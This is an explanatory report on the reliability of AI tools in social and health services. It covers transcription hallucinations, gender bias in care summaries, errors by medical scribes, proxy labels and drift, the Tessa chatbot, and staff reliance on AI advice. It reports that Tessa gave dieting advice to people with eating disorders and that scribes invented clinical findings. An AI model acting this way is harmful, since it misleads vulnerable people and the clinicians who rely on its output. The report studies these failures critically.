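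Five rival services produced no comparable invented content on the same 187 segments, but this is a weak test of the rivals because the researchers had selected those segments for Whisper's failures. A follow-up study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. It compared six services on a wider set of recordings, using transcripts from October 2023, and again found invented content only in Whisper's transcripts. Of 56 confirmed cases, 53 were in recordings of people with aphasia, although these speakers had supplied about 70% of the recordings.

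Choosing another service in 2023 would have avoided the invented sentences, but all six services had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia.

Word error rate can also hide invented text. If Whisper adds a 15-word sentence to a 5,000-word interview, the rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, even if the sentence is a false confession. Whisper scored well on this measure for speakers without aphasia, so a deployer who compared services only by average score could have chosen it without learning that it invents text.

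### What newer systems do

OpenAI's updates reduced the problem, and when Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 transcripts still contained invented text. But Whisper remains in wide use, and developers have trained other models on its transcripts, so its faults can spread to those models, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

Newer systems rarely invent text when they transcribe recordings of people talking. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested several systems built on large language models. Qwen3-ASR, an open model, invented text in 0.014% of English samples, 0.12% of dialect samples and 0.345% of samples that mixed languages. Another model reached almost 1.8% on mixed-language speech, so the risk is still higher for some speakers than others.

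Newer speech recognition systems can still produce text from recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise. The reported rates for Whisper are higher. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which large-v3, one of Whisper's larger versions, produced text for 40.3% of non-speech clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same version, which fell to 27.33% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal signals. The two figures for large-v3 differ so much that the choice of clips must matter a great deal, and none of these rates can be used to predict how often a real interview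 would produce false text.

Removing silence before transcription is a precaution against invented sentences, but it made Whisper lose many whispered words in tests by Mansoor and colleagues. Because this step may also delete quiet disclosures, deployers need to test the whole tool on both long pauses and quiet speech.

### Women's needs in care summaries

A language model can describe two people's identical needs differently, even when it works from an accurate transcript or case note. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), from the London School of Economics (LSE), describes how LSE researcher Sam Rickman tested this on real case notes from 617 adults who used social care. He swapped the person's gender and had language models summarise both versions, which produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, an average of 48 for each person.

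Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men. It more often left out similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. Meta's Llama 3, from the same generation, did not use different language for men and women. Two older models from 2019, one from each company, showed smaller gaps than Gemma. Newer models are therefore not necessarily fairer. A council could avoid this bias by testing models before choosing one.

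The study was a controlled test, so it gives strong evidence that gender caused the difference. It did not test whether social workers would offer women less care after reading the summaries. A model that left out half of everybody's needs could also pass the test, so equal treatment does not mean that a summary is complete. Gemma and Llama have both had newer versions since, and LSE says it is unclear which models councils use.

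A social worker who reads a single summary of a woman's notes is unlikely to notice this kind of bias. Each sentence could reasonably summarize her notes, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many summaries of men and women with the same needs.

### Errors in medical scribes

In Ontario, doctors can buy scribes from 20 vendors approved by the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario. During the selection, the agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the scribes' notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the approved vendors' results.

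| Error in the notes | Approved scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information or suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details of mental health problems in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such problems, or key details of them, in both tests | 6 |

Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody had discussed this in the recording. Accuracy counted for only 4% of each bidder's score, while presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and bidders did not have to reach a minimum mark for accuracy.

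The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that these errors had occurred in testing and not in use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is right that the audit doesn't show how often false information reached a patient's file, and two recordings are too few to estimate any product's error rate. But the audit shows that the province approved products after its own evaluators had found serious errors in the notes those products generated. The results may even make the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors produced the notes offline and could have run a recording several times before choosing which result to submit.

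Fox and colleagues tried to measure how often notes from three scribe products contain errors. They collected 565 notes from 142 consultations, most of them recordings and the rest invented scenarios. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and other runs of AI models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians, one of them an author, upheld 32 of the 33 findings they reviewed without knowing the models' verdicts. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but two of the products recorded it as given.

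The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on the standard of proof. Fox and colleagues told the AI reviewers to reject a suspected error if the note could reasonably be defended. The reviewers confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under these instructions, but the same model confirmed 79.0% under more lenient ones. Across the different standards, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor also explains what its reviewers counted as an error.

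This may explain why studies disagree about omissions. They made up 54% to 86% of errors in four earlier evaluations, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' study. The results look much closer when researchers count the notes that contain omissions instead of the share of errors. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and an earlier pilot in which doctors assessed their own drafts found them in 18%. Omissions are clearly common, but nobody can yet say with confidence that they are the most common error.

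Evidence from patients is more anecdotal. Healthwatch England, which represents people who use health and care services, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and invited people to describe their experiences. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on 44 of these accounts. Several patients found errors that staff had missed. One, who worked in healthcare herself, noticed a wrong diagnosis that staff later told her was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, said the notes did not reflect what they had meant to say. A third person found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

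These accounts show that some errors get past the professional who is supposed to check the note. They cannot show how many, because people chose whether to take part and patients can report only the errors they notice. The poll can't provide that number either, because it measured opinions.

Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a study by one vendor that found unsupported content in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of notes written by doctors. The vendor had an interest in the result, but an error rate for scribes cannot show whether they have made records worse unless it is compared with the rate for doctors.

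### Links from summaries to their sources

One remedy is to link every sentence in a summary to the passage it came from. If the social worker opened the link for Dana's drinking, she would see that Ruth was speaking. The link for "some tiredness" would take her to Dana's own words. The sentence about Leo would have no linked passage, or one that didn't support it.

Links need to lead to the recording, because the transcript itself may be wrong. The deployer then has to store the recording securely for as long as anyone might challenge the record.

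They also do little about omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To find what is missing, someone has to check each point in the conversation against the summary. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) proposes software that maps the concepts in a transcript, identifies those missing from the draft and directs the model to add them. This could restore the visits by Leo's father, if they are in the transcript.

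None of the studies discussed here measured how often practitioners open source links, so the links' practical value is uncertain. Checking every sentence of a 30-sentence summary, at 20 seconds per source, would take ten minutes, which could use up much of the time the tool saved. Busy practitioners will probably open only the links for sentences that look wrong, so they may miss errors that read fluently.

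## Loss of accuracy in new settings and over time

A tool that makes few errors in its pilot can make many more a year later, or in another town. One common reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it processes in use. The users may be different people, or their language may have changed. A tool can also be less accurate than expected because its training labels measured the wrong thing, or because the supplier changed the product. Deployers need to know which cause applies, because retraining on newer data will not correct a bad label or undo a supplier's update.

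### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Developers who want to detect an illness from people's writing rarely have medical records, so they use a proxy label, something easier to collect that they expect to indicate the illness. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three proxies for schizophrenia. Their classifiers, which mostly counted words and phrases, are now outdated, but developers can just as easily train newer software on a bad label.

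The researchers collected tweets from 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation, 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis, and 153 people whose tweets about having a diagnosis two psychiatrists judged genuine. They trained one classifier on each group, with similar Twitter users for comparison. They trained a fourth on the posts of 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers. They then tested all four on the same 20 other patients and nine healthy people.

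| Label used in training | Accuracy on data like the training data | Patients identified | Healthy people cleared | Accuracy on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 89% | 2 of 20 | 4 of 9 | 21% |
| Reports a diagnosis | 72% | 12 of 20 | 2 of 9 | 48% |
| Reports a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 80% | 15 of 20 | 1 of 9 | 55% |
| Clinical diagnosis | 72% | 14 of 20 | 8 of 9 | 76% |

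The classifier that scored best on the kind of data it was trained on did worst on patients. It had learned to recognise talk about mental health, because a support organisation's followers include carers, clinicians and campaigners. It treated "mental health" and "illness" as signs of schizophrenia and swearing as a sign of health, so it missed a patient who swore a lot and flagged a healthy person who joked about being mentally ill. All three proxies were less accurate than labelling all 29 people as patients, which would have been right 69% of the time.

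The test included only 29 people, and the labels may not explain the whole gap. The proxy classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, because the patients' Facebook and Twitter posts had a similarity score of 0.98. But the tweets of people who reported a diagnosis also scored 0.98 against the patients' posts, and the classifier trained on those tweets still failed. The comparison among the three proxies is stronger evidence that the labels matter, because all three came from Twitter and the results improved as the labels got closer to a real diagnosis.

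Even a correct label can go out of date. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that many datasets attach a single self-disclosed diagnosis to posts written over periods of varying length. Someone who has recovered may therefore still be labelled as ill.

The same thing could happen in social work. A council might train software on past referrals to predict which families need help. The label records whom staff referred, so a family that nobody noticed counts as not needing help. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The council's test data would have the same fault, so the software could score well while missing these families.

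A large language model can judge a message from instructions alone, without learning from a proxy label. Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, found that models used this way performed well across several datasets at detecting whether someone was depressed, but struggled to judge severity. A service that has to decide whom to call first needs to know the severity. In *DepressLLM* (2025), GPT-4.1 had a ranking score of 0.875 on clinical interviews, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a model adapted for depression scored 0.880. On written accounts of stress and mood, they scored 0.784 and 0.830.

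Researchers still need correct labels to test these models, and much of the work uses the same few English datasets, as *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) notes. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) lists clinical validity among the field's open questions.

### New people and new platforms

A classifier trained on good labels can fail when it is used on people unlike those in its training data. *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found that mental health models performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. It also found confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well such models work. For example, if the depressed users in a dataset wrote mostly in winter and the others in summer, a classifier could score well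 by recognising the season. These models predate the spread of large language models.

Precision can fall sharply when the messages the software is meant to flag are rarer, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. In the crisis line example above, 100 of 10,000 messages came from people in immediate danger, and 29% of the flags were right. Suppose a charity moves the software to a general advice line where only 20 in 10,000 messages come from people in immediate danger. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 2%, the software will flag 16 of those messages and about 200 others. Precision falls to 7%, and staff who open more than 12 false alarms for every real one may stop taking the flags seriously.

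Disaster response has a similar problem, because every event has its own place names and kind of damage. Aid agencies can use classifiers to find reports of damage or requests for help in social media posts. A classifier trained on tweets about floods might learn that "water" signals damage, but after an earthquake people may mention water because they have none to drink.

Large language models depend less on data from one past event than traditional trained classifiers do. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4, Gemini and Claude outperformed such classifiers without seeing any labelled examples. But they still make many mistakes. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026), GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged only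 about 0.60 to 0.61 across the categories. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. A language model may save an agency from starting again with each disaster, but with scores this low, staff would still have to check its output.

### Language that changes

The same people can also start to write differently. Before 2020, "lockdown" mostly referred to prisons and schools, and a classifier trained then would have misread later messages from people stuck at home. Conflicts change language especially fast. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that protests, ceasefires and escalations can outpace efforts to adapt the models that monitor them.

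*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) tested language models on comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. The researchers prompted models in Bangla, and in some tests added seven examples, including sarcastic comments and ones with an implied political meaning. GPT-4o-mini with examples did best of the prompted models, but these models often missed sarcasm. Models trained on the task made the same kinds of error. The examples helped stronger models more than smaller ones, several of which hardly improved. A charity with a small model therefore can't count on a few recent examples to bring it up to date. GPT-4o-mini is itself a small model from 2024, so larger current models may do better.

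People also reword posts to avoid a filter, as the social media users in the previous examples did. Developers can update the filter, but people can then change their wording again. The filter's decline is hard to notice because the staff who review flagged posts don't see the ones that get past it. The flags they see may be as accurate as before even as the filter misses more posts.

### Changes by the supplier

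Many deployers rent a language model over the internet, so the supplier decides how long each version stays available. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* reports that the best result from a 2025 study could not be replicated exactly because the supplier had withdrawn access to the version of GPT-4 used in that study. A charity that relied on the old result could not have checked it.

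The replacement isn't always better for a given job. The same researchers compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.1, and GPT-4o consistently performed best on their crisis tweets. A deployer whose supplier moved it from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 might therefore get more errors.

A deployer can avoid unannounced updates by running a model on its own computers. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models that can be run this way on posts related to depression and found that the best were competitive with models trained specifically for the task. But the deployer needs staff to run the model, and a model that stays the same will still lose accuracy as people's language changes.

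### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa because it had given dieting advice. Researchers had tested Tessa carefully, but people were using a later version.

A team that included the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built the chatbot Tessa with funding from NEDA. It led users through eight conversations about topics such as body image and exercise. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers excluded anyone who screened positive for one, according to Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*.

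*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to a chatbot or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The chatbot group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder, but depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. These results are useful for a cheap tool, but the trial can't show whether the chatbot works as well as a human helpline because it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list.

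The tested version of Tessa could use only replies that people had written in advance. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was truly rule-based, because it also used an AI algorithm to help select a suitable reply by judging whether the user's message was positive or negative.

Tessa's scripted replies could still be harmful. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa encouraged her to keep recognising her great qualities. The researchers read transcripts at least once a month to find such failures. Seven people reviewed up to 52,129 user comments in six months. The review took up to 60 hours, plus eight meetings and the time to make changes. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, and after many such changes found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments.

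NEDA began offering Tessa to the public in February 2022, and a company called Cass ran it. That year, Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and turn to Tessa. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later denied that Tessa was meant as a replacement. But people who already had an eating disorder, whom the researchers had excluded, now had more reason to try Tessa, so its users had changed as well as its software.

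In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. As Maxwell pointed out, this advice might sound harmless to most people, but it can worsen an eating disorder. A reviewer without knowledge of the illness might have approved it. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

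NEDA said that Cass had changed Tessa without its knowledge or approval. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. It is unclear from public accounts who was right. Either Cass could replace a tested product without telling NEDA, or NEDA had agreed to a feature it did not understand. In both cases, the trial was not evidence that the new replies were safe. A contract requiring notice and fresh tests before any change would have reduced the risk.

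NEDA also suggested that people had attacked the chatbot. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600%, with signs of "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were off-message. That is about 25 messages, but if the total includes scripted answers, the error rate among newly generated ones could be much higher. An attack wouldn't explain Maxwell's experience, because she asked a question that any visitor might ask.

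Thompson also said that NEDA had seen nothing like this before. Yet in October 2022 NEDA had passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said that this wording came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Generative AI may not have been the only unapproved addition. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes another chatbot, built since then for people waiting for treatment, which is also rule-based.

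### Maintaining a model in a humanitarian organisation

Few humanitarian projects that use NLP get beyond the pilot stage, according to *Natural language processing for humanitarian action* (Rocca, Tamagnone and colleagues, 2023), so there is little published evidence about maintenance. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account. Its team, from the AI company Dataminr, built a model for Insecurity Insight, an organisation that tracks violence affecting aid, health care and education. The model reads news articles and flags relevant ones for the organisation's experts to check. Insecurity Insight had few engineers, and the model had to run on a server with only 8 gigabytes of memory.

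Seven experts first labelled articles in English, French and Arabic. The researchers then ran the new model alongside the old one for two weeks and had 1,000 of the new articles labelled. Insecurity Insight had wanted to find at least 85% of relevant articles, but the trial showed that experts would then have to check about 951 English articles a week instead of 46, because the new system drew on a much larger news source. They agreed to a stricter threshold that cut the number to 367, with about 90% of flagged articles relevant. Recall fell to 33% or 41% (the paper gives both figures), so the model would miss more than half of the relevant English articles.

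Four months after launch, the weekly figures were as follows.

| Articles per week | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 450 | 10,550 |
| Flagged as relevant | 54 | 496 |
| Checked by staff | 54 | 171 |
| Confirmed as relevant | 43 | 154 |

The organisation found 3.6 times as many relevant articles by doing 3.2 times as much checking. At five minutes an article, the checking would take about 14 hours a week instead of four and a half. The figures also imply that about two thirds of the flagged articles went unchecked, so staff time had come to limit how much the model could contribute.

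The F1 score for English articles about food security also fell, from 0.679 in the original test to 0.014 in use. The researchers read articles with high scores and found that unclear instructions had led reviewers to label them incorrectly, so the low F1 score was not good evidence that the model had failed. Retraining the model on those labels would have reproduced the reviewers' mistakes.

Precision fell in all three languages in the last month of data, which the researchers thought may have been because live news had shifted. They gave Insecurity Insight a way to monitor the model and a procedure for retraining it on new labels, but report no results from retraining. This left the work to an organisation with few engineers. If it labels only the articles that the model flags, the new labels will include none of the relevant articles that the model misses. *Becoming Good at AI for Good*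 (2021) had already warned that deployed models need engineering time over the long term.

### Why small organisations miss the decline

Software usually keeps running normally after it becomes less accurate, and staff see only its output. They can estimate precision by checking flagged cases. To estimate recall, they also have to read cases the software did not flag, which is slow when true cases are rare.

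In the crisis line example, the software misses 20 people in danger among about 9,700 unflagged messages. A manager who reads 500 of these at random should expect to find one missed case. If recall then falls from 80% to 40%, she should expect to find three. She would still have nearly a one in five chance of finding one or none and concluding that nothing has changed. Larger samples would help, but a local charity may not have the staff to read them.

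Small samples also make it hard to track precision in each language. Insecurity Insight's model flagged 129 Arabic articles a week, of which staff checked 17 and confirmed 14. After a month of checks at that rate, the estimate of precision would still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A moderate decline in precision for Arabic articles could continue for months before anyone could distinguish it from chance.

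Rare but serious errors are even easier to miss. If 25 of Tessa's 25,000 messages were harmful, a reviewer who read a random 1% of all the messages would probably have found none. A monthly review of every message, which the researchers had done during development, could have caught the harmful ones, but possibly weeks after users received them. Users who trusted the harmful advice would have had no reason to complain. The public warnings about Tessa came from Ostroff and Maxwell, who both worked in the field and recognised the advice as harmful.

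## How practitioners learn when to rely on a system

Few practitioners know a subject as well as Maxwell knew eating disorders, so most have to learn from experience which outputs to believe. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe this learning as a cycle. A person starts with an expectation based on her training, what colleagues say and how the software looks. That expectation affects whether she relies on the system. Using the system shows her how well it works, and she revises her expectation before the next case. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

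People correct a mistaken expectation of a system only if they keep using it and find out when it was wrong. A social worker who gives up on a summarising tool after one bad draft never finds out whether later drafts are better. A colleague who trusts the tool may stop comparing its drafts with what she remembers, so she sees no errors that could change her mind.

### Why feedback is poor in social work

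Someone who supervises an autopilot or a factory control system often sees a failure within minutes, but in social work feedback may come much later. If a benefits adviser wrongly tells a client that a cash gift doesn't count as income, a review may not find the resulting overpayment until months later. By then the adviser may not remember whether the answer came from a chatbot.

Many mistakes never surface. A client who is wrongly told that she doesn't qualify for a benefit probably won't apply, so no official decision will contradict the advice. Crisis counsellors rarely learn what happened to a texter after the conversation ended.

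Acting on a system's prediction can change the outcome that would have tested it. Suppose software flags a family as high risk, the council sends help, and the child comes to no harm. The flag may have been wrong, or the help may have worked, and the social worker can't tell which. Flags can also seem more accurate than they are, because staff who look harder at flagged families will find more problems in them.

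Without good feedback, practitioners tend to judge a system by what they already believe about a case. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to fit a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to old data and didn't account for context. They may often have been right, but a caseworker who explains every disagreement this way will learn nothing from the cases where the score was right.

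### Rare events and false alarms

Even prompt, accurate feedback can mislead people when real cases are rare. In the crisis line example, 100 of 10,000 messages came from people in immediate danger. Suppose the charity lowers the software's threshold so that it misses fewer of these messages.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 5% |
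| Real cases flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 198 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are real | 80 of 278, or 29% | 90 of 585, or 15% |

A counsellor now opens between five and six false alarms for every real case. If the flags arrive in random order, nearly one in five runs of ten flags will contain no real case. She learns, correctly, that the next flag is probably false, and may start to read flagged messages faster. But the flags are still very informative, because about 15% of flagged messages are real cases, compared with about 0.1% of the rest.

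The lower threshold sends counsellors ten more cases of people in danger. If the extra reading makes counsellors overlook one in nine of the real cases they open, that gain disappears. This assumes that they overlooked none before, so the true break-even point may differ, but a small drop in attention can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive setting.

Counsellors' trust in the software also depends on what the charity tells them about it. A counsellor who hears that it "catches 90% of people at risk" could easily think that 90% of flags are real, and after one shift she would conclude that the software doesn't work. If the charity tells her at the start that about one flag in seven is real, that shift will match what she expected.

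### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers need to know what they would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to make a judgement, show them the software's advice, and then let them change their minds. They calculate two measures from the cases where the person and the software disagree:

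- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

Suppose a benefits adviser answers 100 questions and then sees a chatbot's suggestion for each.

| Her first answer | Suggestion | Questions | What she does | Right in the end |
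|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | Keeps her answer | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm on 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18 of 30, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 15 of 20, or 75%. She gets 73 answers right, compared with 60 on her own and 70 for the chatbot. This meets the demanding standard that Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance, that the person and the software together do better than either would alone.

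Suppose a colleague gives the same first answers but switches on 27 of the 30 questions where the chatbot is right, and keeps her own answer on only 5 of the 20 where it is wrong. Her scores are 90% and 25%, and she gets 72 answers right. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see almost no difference between the two, even though the colleague gave 15 clients a wrong answer after first having the right one, and the adviser did this to five. The adviser needs to accept more good suggestions, while the colleague needs to question more bad ones.

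Both measures require practitioners to make their own judgement before they see the system's output, which they often don't do in everyday work. A social worker who opens a finished summary has no earlier version of her own to compare it with. A deployer could instead run an exercise with past cases whose answers it knows. Showing staff which cases they got wrong would also give them the feedback that their work lacks.

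### Caseworkers and a benefits chatbot

The best evidence from social services comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit for low-income households. The questions were hard because they drew on errors that government auditors had found in real cases. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by choosing in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

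| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the weakest chatbots helped on average, but further improvements to the best ones added little. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

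The same caseworkers also often followed bad advice. On 35 questions where some participants had seen a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 19%. The trial didn't record first judgements, but these averages allow a rough estimate of the two measures. If right suggestions never misled anyone and wrong ones never helped, caseworkers accepted about 56% of the right suggestions they needed and resisted about 49% of the wrong ones that could have misled them.

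Whether a chatbot helps depends on how hard the question is. On easy questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, while a wrong one reduced it by about two thirds. A chatbot would therefore have to be right on more than about 80% of easy questions to avoid doing harm. On hard questions, caseworkers alone scored 22%. A right suggestion raised this to 68% and a wrong one cut it to 13%, so a chatbot would help if it were right on more than about a sixth of them. The figures for easy questions come from only four questions, so the 80% threshold is approximate, but the contrast with hard questions is large. It suggests that caseworkers should answer familiar questions themselves and use the chatbot for unfamiliar ones.

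Using the chatbot didn't teach caseworkers how good it was. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and agreement didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality or during the test. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. Someone who follows 70% of suggestions regardless of quality will reject many good ones and accept many bad ones, which would explain why over-reliance and under-reliance appeared in the same trial.

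The trial probably shows the benefits under favourable conditions, because caseworkers didn't have to write their own prompts and experts had picked the best suggestions. Nava, which built the chatbot on which the trial was modelled, offers a real version that scored 85% on multiple-choice questions but only 76% on a sample of open-ended ones. More than a third of participants failed a difficult attention check, though excluding them gave similar results.

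Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe Nava's own 14-week pilot of the chatbot. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. That average is about one prompt a week, which gives a caseworker little chance to learn which answers to believe. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training and supported one another. Nava advertises a 40% improvement in accuracy, which is a relative improvement; the trial measured a gain of 21 percentage points.

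### Physicians and translations they cannot read

Unlike a caseworker reading a chatbot's answer, a nurse who uses Khaya to translate for a Twi-speaking patient can't read the output, so she needs some other aid to decide whether to rely on it. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared two such aids in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real hospital discharge instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with one of the two aids.

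Thirty physicians saw a label indicating whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The label came from quality estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is without using a correct version for comparison. The other 35 saw a back-translation, Google's translation of the Chinese back into English, which they could compare with the original.

Overall, the labels helped physicians more than back-translation did. Mehandru and colleagues used a score, with a maximum of 100, that rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. Physicians' average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, while back-translation made no significant difference. But back-translation was much more useful for the translations that could do most harm.

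| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Right decisions with label | Right decisions with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 40% | 89% |
| Draining a knee | High | 37% | 91% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 53% | 94% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medication | Life-threatening | 80% | 97% |

The software's labels were misleading for the risky translations. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the 28 translations to carry at least a moderate risk, but the software gave only two of these its clearest warning. It gave five its middle label and two its best. A good average score can hide this problem because it counts a mistake about a trivial sentence the same as a mistake about a dangerous one.

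Back-translation can introduce a new error or hide the original one, and only 31% of physicians using it made the right decision about an instruction to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin. The study tested only one language pair and deliberately included many faulty translations. In ordinary use, dangerous errors would be rarer, and physicians might compare the two English versions less carefully.

Physicians were asked afterwards how confident they would be in using their aid at work. They rated the labels 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6, even though back-translation protected patients better from the most serious errors. An organization that chose between the two by asking staff could therefore pick the less safe one.

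### Explanations that persuade

Developers often add explanations to help people notice mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 80 online workers to judge whether claims written to fool people were true or false. Some saw only the claim, some also saw passages from Wikipedia, and others saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same passages.

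| What people saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time overall and 49% of the time on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. On average, the explanations worked as well as the passages and saved time, but people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Participants said they found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

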